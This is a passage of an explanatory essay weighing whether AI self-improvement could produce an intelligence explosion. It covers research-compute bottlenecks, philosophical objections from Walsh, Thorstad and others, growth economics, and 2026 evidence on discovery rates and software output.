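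The data cannot show which specification is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff figures do not separate researchers from salespeople. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu set them at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate put OpenAI's compute for experiments that year at nine times the compute for its final training runs. The results could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though a constant error would not affect them. A changing ratio would matter most for the second specification, where a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed.

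So the dispute depends on whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave. If researchers can extrapolate from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion as long as the factor stays at a thousand. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, they could keep increasing the number of useful experiments they run on the same chips.

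The record of past improvements gives sceptics some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements seem to help only when there is a lot of compute. In an extreme case, capability might equal training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. With training compute fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 would double capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further would have no effect.

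However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that get more from small training runs, as university groups already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement on fixed compute may still be possible, though research would take a different direction.

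An experiment could directly test how well research labour substitutes for compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue for such an experiment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers or AI labour and others more compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

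Data could also be a bottleneck. If much of what counts as algorithmic progress is really better training data, AI researchers would have to keep finding or making it. Laboratories can probably benefit from filtering web text only once. Reinforcement learning tasks look more promising, since AI systems could help design new ones. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new training text suggests that AI researchers could do much of this work, but the comparison required experiments. Patel estimated that the computing cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000.

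### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is much further from the threshold than Cunningham and colleagues do. Their figures imply that it would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is to reach the threshold. Naam used the same model and concluded that it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden jump to superintelligence. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

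Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI. The number of tokens its models processed per researcher, a measure of how much AI the staff were using, grew 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of AI use therefore went with about 7 per cent more experiments. If research effort had grown 1.6-fold over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues used, it would have grown 3 per cent per point, a fifth of what they think a self-sustaining loop needs.

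The number of experiments is a better measure of research than the number of tokens, but it may understate AI's contribution. AI might have improved the choice of experiments or helped people learn more from each one. A shortage of chips might also have limited the number of experiments, though that would support the view that compute is a bottleneck.

Naam's essay appeared on 27 September 2026, less than six weeks before METR's report on Anthropic. The doubling that METR found counts against his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. It is much weaker evidence against his argument about diminishing returns, because a laboratory can speed up for a while by adding more AI, chips and people, even if each addition achieves less than the last.

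In October, Naam (2026) responded to the argument that laboratories will be able to run enormous numbers of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson, for example, describe the equivalent of millions of top-notch human researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam distinguishes between speed and the ability to solve harder problems. A large team of agents can get through many tasks at once. But in the experiments he reviewed, adding agents did much less to help them solve problems that had been too hard for a small group, and the benefit sometimes levelled off.

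This makes sense if the agents are copies of one model, since they share its blind spots. It is strong evidence that a million copies of today's models would not make the conceptual breakthroughs Naam thinks an explosion would need, but weaker evidence about a loop in which the models keep improving, because each generation would be able to solve some of the harder problems. Naam accepts that better ways of dividing research among agents could change his conclusion.

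Other sceptics doubt that faster work inside a laboratory turns into faster progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected coding assistants to bring at least a year of rapid advances, but argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that friction would prevent a runaway. In effect, he argued that much of each gain is lost before it reaches the next model, or, in Burtsev's terms, that χ is well below 1.

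The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that a year earlier, many people had expected an explosion of new software once AI wrote nearly all of the code. Many companies have since reached roughly that point, but they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that lies between well-defined tasks, such as deciding what to do next, because nobody can specify it well enough to hand over. On this view, a laboratory could automate every task on its list and still be limited by how fast its staff work.

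Narayanan also described a "production-progress paradox" in science. Individual researchers have become more productive, yet by most measures science as a whole has slowed down. AI could make this worse if researchers all use similar models and end up with similar ideas. The paradox is less of a concern for AI laboratories than for most sciences, because they can measure some kinds of progress within days, such as how much compute a new method saves. It applies more to the search for a new approach, whose value may only become clear years later.

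On 24 November, Patel replied to several objections, including one from Jim, a reader who uses AI at work every day and said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely accepted Jim's observation. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and he said they are still worse than people at almost everything. But he makes an exception for AI research, where success can be measured and checked, and he expects that research to produce models that can learn Jim's job.

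This explains how research could speed up sharply while little changes in most offices. But checkable measures do not guarantee that improvements keep coming. In the NanoGPT experiment, the agents had an almost perfect measure, the time taken to train the model, and they still stopped finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars. Patel's case is stronger if the next generation of models can find the harder improvements. METR could test this by giving each new model the same task and recording how much it spends before its progress stops.

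## Are there reasons of principle why it could not happen?

Nobody has found a reason of principle that rules out a singularity. Several critics have argued against the idea without relying on how fast AI is improving today, and they make a good case that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable and might not be sudden. But most of their arguments depend on how hard it is to improve AI, which people can find out only by measuring.

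The best-known list of objections has six entries and comes from *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had raised much the same objections in 2015 but still thought a singularity more likely than not. He replied to all six of Walsh's objections in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017).

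### Speed and the human level

Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argued that faster chips alone do not make a machine more intelligent, just as a dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has done the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. This is speculation, but his other example is better. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, was too slow to recognise live speech, so some abilities do depend on speed.

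Walsh's point is sound against anyone who expects superintelligence from Moore's law alone. It matters less to the argument from machine learning, because training gives models new abilities as well as speed. Speed also becomes very important once a machine can do research at all. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think a million times faster than a person, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes a "speed explosion", meaning a rapid growth in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, though people could lose track of events in either.

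Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point. People vary widely in intelligence, and advocates rarely specify whether a machine has to surpass the average person or the cleverest. Yampolskiy appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following rules with unlimited time and paper. But a cheap laptop with enough memory can do this too, and no laptop has started an intelligence explosion.

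A better reply is that the human level matters for a practical reason. People do AI research now, and it takes decades to raise and educate a new researcher. Once a machine can do the job, a laboratory can copy it. The important threshold is therefore skill at AI research, not human intelligence in general. Walsh's objection works against vague talk of "human-level AI", but the four steps specify the work AI has to take over.

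### Getting better at getting better

Walsh considered his argument about "meta-intelligence" one of the strongest against a singularity. A program that learns to recognise speech doesn't also learn to improve its learning algorithm, and by 2016 people had made every improvement to deep learning. He saw the same pattern in humans, who find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners. Scores on intelligence tests have risen over the past century, but slowly.

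Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too, so it would improve its successor if improvement was possible. But a definition cannot show that improvement is possible, and Yampolskiy admitted that the objection was probably the strongest of the six.

Walsh's evidence about deep learning is out of date, since AI now does much of the work of building AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes systems that work on the algorithms and infrastructure behind AI. In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. It has found better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres and faster code for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in machine learning. Another system, POISE, discovers new algorithms for training language models. The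 comparison with people is also weak, because nobody can edit or copy a brain as engineers edit and copy software.

Skill at mathematics and skill at improving AI are distinct and may rise at very different rates, so rapid improvement on a general benchmark does not show how quickly AI is getting better at AI research.

### Shrinking gains and hard limits

Walsh argued that a machine could improve itself for ever without becoming even twice as intelligent if each improvement were only half as large as the last. Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number.

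The series grows extremely slowly, though. A machine that started at 1 and gained 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 would need more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10. At one improvement a month, that would take a thousand years. Yampolskiy's series shows that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, but an explosion also requires improvements to arrive faster and faster. All of these patterns are mathematically possible, so only measurements like those of Cunningham and colleagues can show which one AI research follows.

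Walsh also cited the "complexity brake" proposed by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Allen thought each advance in understanding the mind would demand more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. This is a good reason to expect slow progress from people who want to understand intelligence before they build it, but machine learning has progressed a long way without that understanding.

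Intelligence may also have an upper limit. No machine can send signals faster than light, and Walsh suggested that complex systems have other limits too. His example was Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain sizes that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He conceded that people might not be close to the limits of intelligence, but he saw little reason to think they were far from them either. Yampolskiy replied that the limits might be too far away to matter.

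Biology constrains the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and sends signals along its nerves at roughly 100 metres a second. A data centre has none of these restrictions. In some tasks, however, performance cannot go much higher. Yampolskiy mentioned draughts, which researchers solved in 2007, so extra intelligence cannot improve on perfect play. A limit on intelligence as a whole would prevent a singularity only if it lay near the human level. In Burtsev's simulations, a more distant limit ended the acceleration after superintelligence had arrived.

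### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. Suppose a method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n. A thousandfold increase in speed then raises the largest n solvable in a given time by only log₂(1,000), or about 10. The table gives the largest problem that a computer can solve in an hour with this method and with two faster ones.

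| Steps per second | Method needing 2ⁿ steps | Method needing 2ⁿᐟ² steps | Method needing n³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion | 41 | 83 | about 15,300 |
| One trillion | 51 | 103 | about 153,000 |
| One quadrillion | 61 | 123 | about 1.5 million |

Walsh objected that even exponential progress in AI cannot overcome problems like the one in the first column. The other columns show why this objection is less decisive than it looks. A better method can be more than a million times faster, and finding better methods is what an intelligent machine would be for. Some problems have no such method, but Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve those, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

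An approximate answer is often enough. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and the known exact methods can take exponentially long. Yet a fast method published in 1976 always finds a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. Walsh accepted that AI mostly relies on approximate methods and that complexity results usually describe the worst case. He added, correctly, that approximation has limits too. For some problems, finding even a close approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer.

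But these limits apply to people as well, and computers became better than humans at chess without examining every possible game. Chen and colleagues also describe a formal result that a program cannot revise itself into one that computes the uncomputable, but as far as anyone knows, people can't compute it either.

Complexity would prevent an explosion if designing better AI were a problem like the one in the first column. Each thousandfold increase in research would then produce the same small step, much as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Nothing in complexity theory shows that AI design is such a problem.

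### Thorstad and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence. He criticized only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above ours, which he found implausible. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a model of such growth, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18.

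Thorstad argued that such an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability, so its advocates need very good evidence. Showing that the growth is physically possible, which he did not deny, isn't enough. He gave four reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, resources and physical laws impose limits, and intelligence improves much more slowly than the hardware behind it.

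As evidence for the last of these, he notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites researchers who found that exponential increases in compute brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

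Thorstad is right that people who predict a singularity have to supply the evidence, but how much they need depends on what they claim. It is extraordinary to predict that acceleration will continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. A much smaller claim is that research will speed up severalfold once AI does most of it, and even that might be enough for people to lose control of events.

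Thorstad criticised Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in step with intelligence. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this case comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is not evidence about later generations. He also objected that Chalmers moved from intelligence to design ability without justifying the step, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. Both objections succeed in showing that the example does not support the thesis, but they do not refute the thesis itself.

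Bostrom had more detailed reasons. He described progress with a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom supposed that AI had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort. This would mean that recalcitrance had fallen in proportion to 1/I, where I is the system's level of intelligence. Once the AI does the work of improving itself, effort also rises in proportion to I, so intelligence grows explosively, at a rate proportional to I².

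Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concluded that recalcitrance had been rising and that Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth.

The correction is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times, so the return to research was about 5. That is far above the 1 that a fully automated loop needs to speed up. Recalcitrance, as Bostrom defined it, still fell steeply. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other claim, that a thousand times the hardware yields far less than a thousand times the research ability.

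Copying makes that claim harder to defend. Even if twice the hardware doesn't make an AI researcher twice as clever, it can run two of them. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) assume that research labour grows roughly in step with the number of copies. When Kirk-Giannini announced the paper on a forum, a reader objected that identical copies cannot replace researchers with different ideas and backgrounds. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of one talented engineer could retrain and develop ideas of their own, whereas a company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory", with all the original engineer's blind spots. The experiments on teams of agents that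 Naam reviewed support the reader on hard problems, but not on work that can be split into separate tasks.

### Better by whose standard?

A newer objection is that a system cannot improve itself without an outside signal of what counts as better. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio compared a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. Salvaggio also argued that self-improvement needs variety, while copies of one model tend to converge on the same tasks.

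Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) state the objection formally in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. If a new model learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training gives an exact copy, and nothing in the process makes any deviation from that copy an improvement. In practice, each generation may miss rare examples in the previous one's output, so variety gradually disappears, which researchers call *model collapse*.

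A simple case shows how much outside information a loop needs. Suppose a fraction α of what each generation learns comes from the real world and the rest from the previous model. Each generation then removes a fraction α of the remaining error, so the share left after many generations is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

If α shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1 per cent of the error remains after 99 generations, and it keeps falling towards zero. If α shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains for ever. The outside share can therefore shrink to almost nothing, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Chen and colleagues had reported a stricter claim by Hector Zenil, that a loop degenerates whenever the outside share vanishes. Zenil and colleagues now reject that version as too strong.

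They also give the best answer to the objection, which is that a machine working without human help can still get feedback from outside itself. It could read instruments, run experiments and submit its proofs to a checker, each of which can show that it is wrong. AI research has such signals too, including how well a new model predicts text it has not seen. The objection therefore applies only to a system that gets no outside feedback, and laboratories have no need to run one.

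A fixed supply of data does not necessarily stop progress either. The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that generated its own training material from a fixed dataset and improved beyond what it had learned from the human-collected data. The thesis attributes its results to quantity: "Human data is better, but AI data is infinite." A fixed dataset can imply more than a model has already learned from it, just as the rules of chess determine the best move in every position but finding that move takes an enormous amount of work.

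It is harder to find a signal for which goals are worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues warn of "frame lock-in", in which a loop keeps improving on a measure that no longer matters. They describe an AI system that ran the later stages of a language model's training for several weeks without human help. Its scores on an internal test reached record highs while its results on an outside leaderboard did not improve. The system detected the mismatch, stopped relying on the internal test and finished eighth of about 4,000 entrants. This impressive recovery depended on the leaderboard, and people had chosen the goal.

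Other systems recover less well. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff", in which a research loop's judgement about what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate. Chen and colleagues report another test, in which twelve leading models were too optimistic about the soundness of research proposals. These weaknesses of present systems do not prove that a machine could never choose its own goals well. Human scientists have no infallible signal either, and often learn only years later whether a question was worth asking.

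### Any singularity, or only a sudden one?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives an argument that applies only to a sudden takeoff: experiments take time, however clever the experimenter is. In Hendrik Luuk's model, an agent picks a productive idea with probability

β + (1 − β)r

where β is its intelligence, from 0 to 1, and r is the share of ideas that would work. If 1 per cent of ideas would work, an agent with a β of 0.9 finds them 8.3 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. Its advantage can never exceed nine times, however rare good ideas are. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when a test took one.

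The ceiling partly reflects how Luuk built the model. Both agents choose from the same list, so the cleverer one can't think of a new idea or replace an experiment with a calculation. He also accepts that the delay matters much less in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, though a large training run can still take months.

The table sorts the objections by what they would rule out if they were correct.

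| Objection | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Speed is not intelligence | a singularity from faster hardware alone |
| The human level is not special | a sudden takeoff just because AI reaches that level |
| Skill at tasks is not skill at self-improvement | any singularity, if AI never becomes good enough at AI research |
| Diminishing returns | any singularity if the gains soon run out; otherwise only a sudden one |
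| Limits to intelligence | any singularity, if the limit is near the human level |
| Computational complexity | any singularity, if designing better AI is exponentially hard |
| Thorstad's burden of proof | neither, but it lowers the probability of sustained acceleration |
| Need for an outside signal | any singularity from a sealed loop; a sudden one if the signal arrives slowly |
| Experiments take time | only a sudden singularity |

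Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of a philosophy talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

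## Would better AI soon transform the world outside the laboratories?

Better AI would probably transform software and mathematics well before the rest of the economy. Evidence as of late 2026 shows that AI has had little effect so far on total output or employment. An explosion in AI research could still spread quickly to the rest of the economy if it produced machines able to do nearly every job. But any essential work that stayed slow would limit how fast everything else could grow, and economists disagree about how much.

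### Narrow and broad gains

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a model's *narrow* capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from its *broad* capability, which is skill at the work that makes up the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so research could accelerate while broad capability lagged behind.

Whether better AI soon transforms the wider world depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves broad capability, and on whether that effect shrinks as efficiency rises. Suppose the feedback inside AI research has a total strength of 1.4, above the threshold of 1 needed to sustain itself, and each 1 per cent rise in efficiency shrinks the effect on broad capability by 0.5 per cent, because data about ordinary work are scarce. The total for broad capability is then 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so its percentage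 growth slows even as research keeps speeding up.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but little progress in messier fields. It could also become broad. A system built to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn on the job from very little experience, and such models could learn other jobs quickly.

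In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) tries to explain why leading industry researchers expect AI to be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He thinks they are impressed by how fast models are improving at engineering. He agrees that models will soon be superhuman at running large clusters of chips, which will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect easier experiments to change the nature of the models.

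Nathan Lambert is optimistic about efficiency because developers can measure training speed and the cost of an answer exactly, which lets AI agents work on both. He expects agents to bring today's chips close to their maximum performance within a few years. Larger gains would then require designing new chips together with the models, which takes longer. He also thinks laboratories could plausibly automate research on the first stage of training in two or three years, at least for the current class of models. AI would become much cheaper and spread widely, but it might have no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

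Lambert concedes much of the second step, since he accepts that AI will take over much of the research but disputes what it will find. His argument is strong for efficiency gains that have a known ceiling, but weaker for the search for new designs, because nobody can know in advance that millions of cheap experiments would only improve current designs.

### If a tenth of the work stays slow

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them free and instant. The remaining hour takes as long as before, so a worker can finish ten such jobs in the time that one used to take. Output per hour rises tenfold at most, however good the AI gets at the other nine hours. More generally, if AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

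1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 90% of the work 10 times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. If AI can speed up only half of the work, the whole can never be more than twice as fast.

A tenfold rise would still be enormous, since an economy whose productivity grows by 2 per cent a year needs 116 years to achieve it. The slow tenth prevents endless acceleration, but AI could still transform the world. How quickly it does so depends on how soon it can do the other nine tenths, and on whether companies can redesign jobs to avoid the slow part.

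In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls such steps "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of these links, so the large gains will come late.

### The economics of explosive growth

Whole economies have weak links too. Farming became far more productive over the past two centuries, and its share of the economy shrank as food got cheaper. People spent more of their money on services that had hardly become more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

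In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost none. Yet growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

Even full automation might not be enough to transform the world soon. Power stations face physical limits on their efficiency that intelligence cannot remove. Aghion and colleagues compare the search for new ideas to fishing. AI might improve the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond", so ideas may still get harder to find, for machines as well as people.

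They also show how an explosion could happen. If machines can do every task in research, and existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, incomes reach infinity in finite time in their model. Partial automation can have the same effect if tasks substitute for one another fairly easily. Let α be the share of tasks that machines do in producing goods and β their share in research. Let σ measure how strongly ideas raise output, and φ how strongly existing ideas help people find new ones. Growth explodes if

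σβ / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

If α, β and φ are all one half, the left-hand side equals 2σ, so any σ above one half is enough. This result requires the elasticity of substitution between tasks to be 1. If it is lower, the tasks that still need humans hold growth back until machines can do all of them.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add the loop Altman described, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips to run more AI. Some of that AI works on better algorithms and chips, so each further dollar spent on AI buys more work. Growth becomes explosive once a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

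Using past returns to research, Davidson and colleagues roughly calculate that automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector would be enough to lead to a singularity. In another rough calculation, fully automating software research and automating a little elsewhere leads to one within six years. Both calculations leave out bottlenecks, which they acknowledge matter. They argue that AI could overcome these by taking over new tasks fast enough, but add that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

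Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, include the weak links in their analysis. They used American data to estimate how much automation had contributed to growth, and used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work, and that 87 per cent of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in that year.

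Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures and call their numbers preliminary. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even a model that includes bottlenecks can therefore produce explosive growth within a working lifetime, though not within a few years.

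*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the slow tasks that limit overall output. The pace of automation also matters. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 per cent by then because it expects automation to come earlier. Jones and Tonetti's model bases the pace of automation on history, which would be a poor guide once a superintelligence arrived, because a superintelligence would by definition do virtually all intellectual work. Physical work would then be the main weak link, and its pace would depend on robots, factories and energy.

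### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in economic statistics for signs that growth was about to explode. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace everything else, because people still need physical goods such as food. Growth can rise without limit if information easily replaces labour and materials in production, but otherwise better computers eventually stop affecting growth.

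If cheap, fast-improving goods easily replace others, people should spend a growing share of their money on them. In one test, Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that goods whose prices fell fastest generally took a shrinking share. A growing share would have been a sign only of faster growth, because a singularity in his sense requires easy substitution in production.

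Nordhaus also simulated an economy in which information capital improves by 10 per cent a year and replaces labour fairly easily. Growth speeds up and capital takes a rising share of income, even though the pace of innovation stays constant. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, which discusses an early version of the study, the evidence contradicted four of the model's six predictions. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

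The tests show that seventy years of cheaper computing had not brought the economy close to a singularity. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do research, which did not exist then. They also would not detect the start of an intelligence explosion inside a few companies, because those companies employ too few people to affect national statistics. Nordhaus wanted economists to keep updating the tests, and figures from the late 2020s would make them much more informative.

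### Why adoption might take decades

In most of these models, companies switch to a machine as soon as it costs less than a person. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think real adoption is much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a better AI model from building useful products with it. People then have to start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits have to adapt. Faster AI research directly speeds up only the invention.

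Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades after the first power stations, when owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a prediction was of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology but compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet, and they expect the transformation to take decades.

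People who expect faster change can answer that electricity needed new wires, motors and buildings, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model. A machine that could do a remote worker's entire job would also need less reorganisation than a tool, since companies already know how to instruct and supervise a new employee. New companies could start with AI staff and undercut the old ones, so nobody would have to persuade cautious managers. A sufficiently capable AI could even plan the reorganisation.

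This reply is convincing if the gains are broad. If AI can do only some of the tasks in each job, companies still have to reorganise around the people who do the rest. AI also doesn't shorten clinical trials or make the public more willing to accept it. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

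### Are discoveries coming faster?

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of pace in public records of discoveries (METR, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). The clearest change was in finding security flaws in software. Disclosed flaws in OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in 2026 up to early August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. In the Firefox browser, disclosed flaws rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods.

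Some of this rise may reflect more money and effort spent looking for flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew by 45 per cent compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10 per cent. That gap may close, because attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to damage the whole chain. A narrow AI that excelled at hacking could therefore do great harm before AI brought broad gains to the economy.

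METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but called this hard to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers does not measure their value. The data also stop in early August, so they miss the autumn's mathematical results.

The third field, optimisation, is the closest to AI research, and it showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including chess programs, file compression and the training of small neural networks. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013. METR found only one Stockfish change credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 per cent faster. AI cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about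 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

METR points out that AI laboratories may be keeping their best discoveries secret. That could explain why public records show little progress in training methods. Secrecy is a less likely explanation for chess, where the laboratories have little to hide, though they also have little reason to spend money on it. The result is evidence against the idea that AI already speeds up progress on every problem with a measurable score, but it cannot show how fast algorithms are improving inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

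In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026), Brand looked for broader effects of AI in scientific papers. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and mathematical errors had not become rarer since 2022. These counts would not show whether results had become more important, and research from 2026 may take a while to be published.

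### More code, but not much more software

Software should be among the first industries to benefit, because AI is unusually good at writing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

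| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. People still had to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so each is of little use without the other. If the two started out equally important at a single stage, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26 per cent.

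They also examined four app marketplaces. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in Apple's store and in Google's store for browser extensions. But the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

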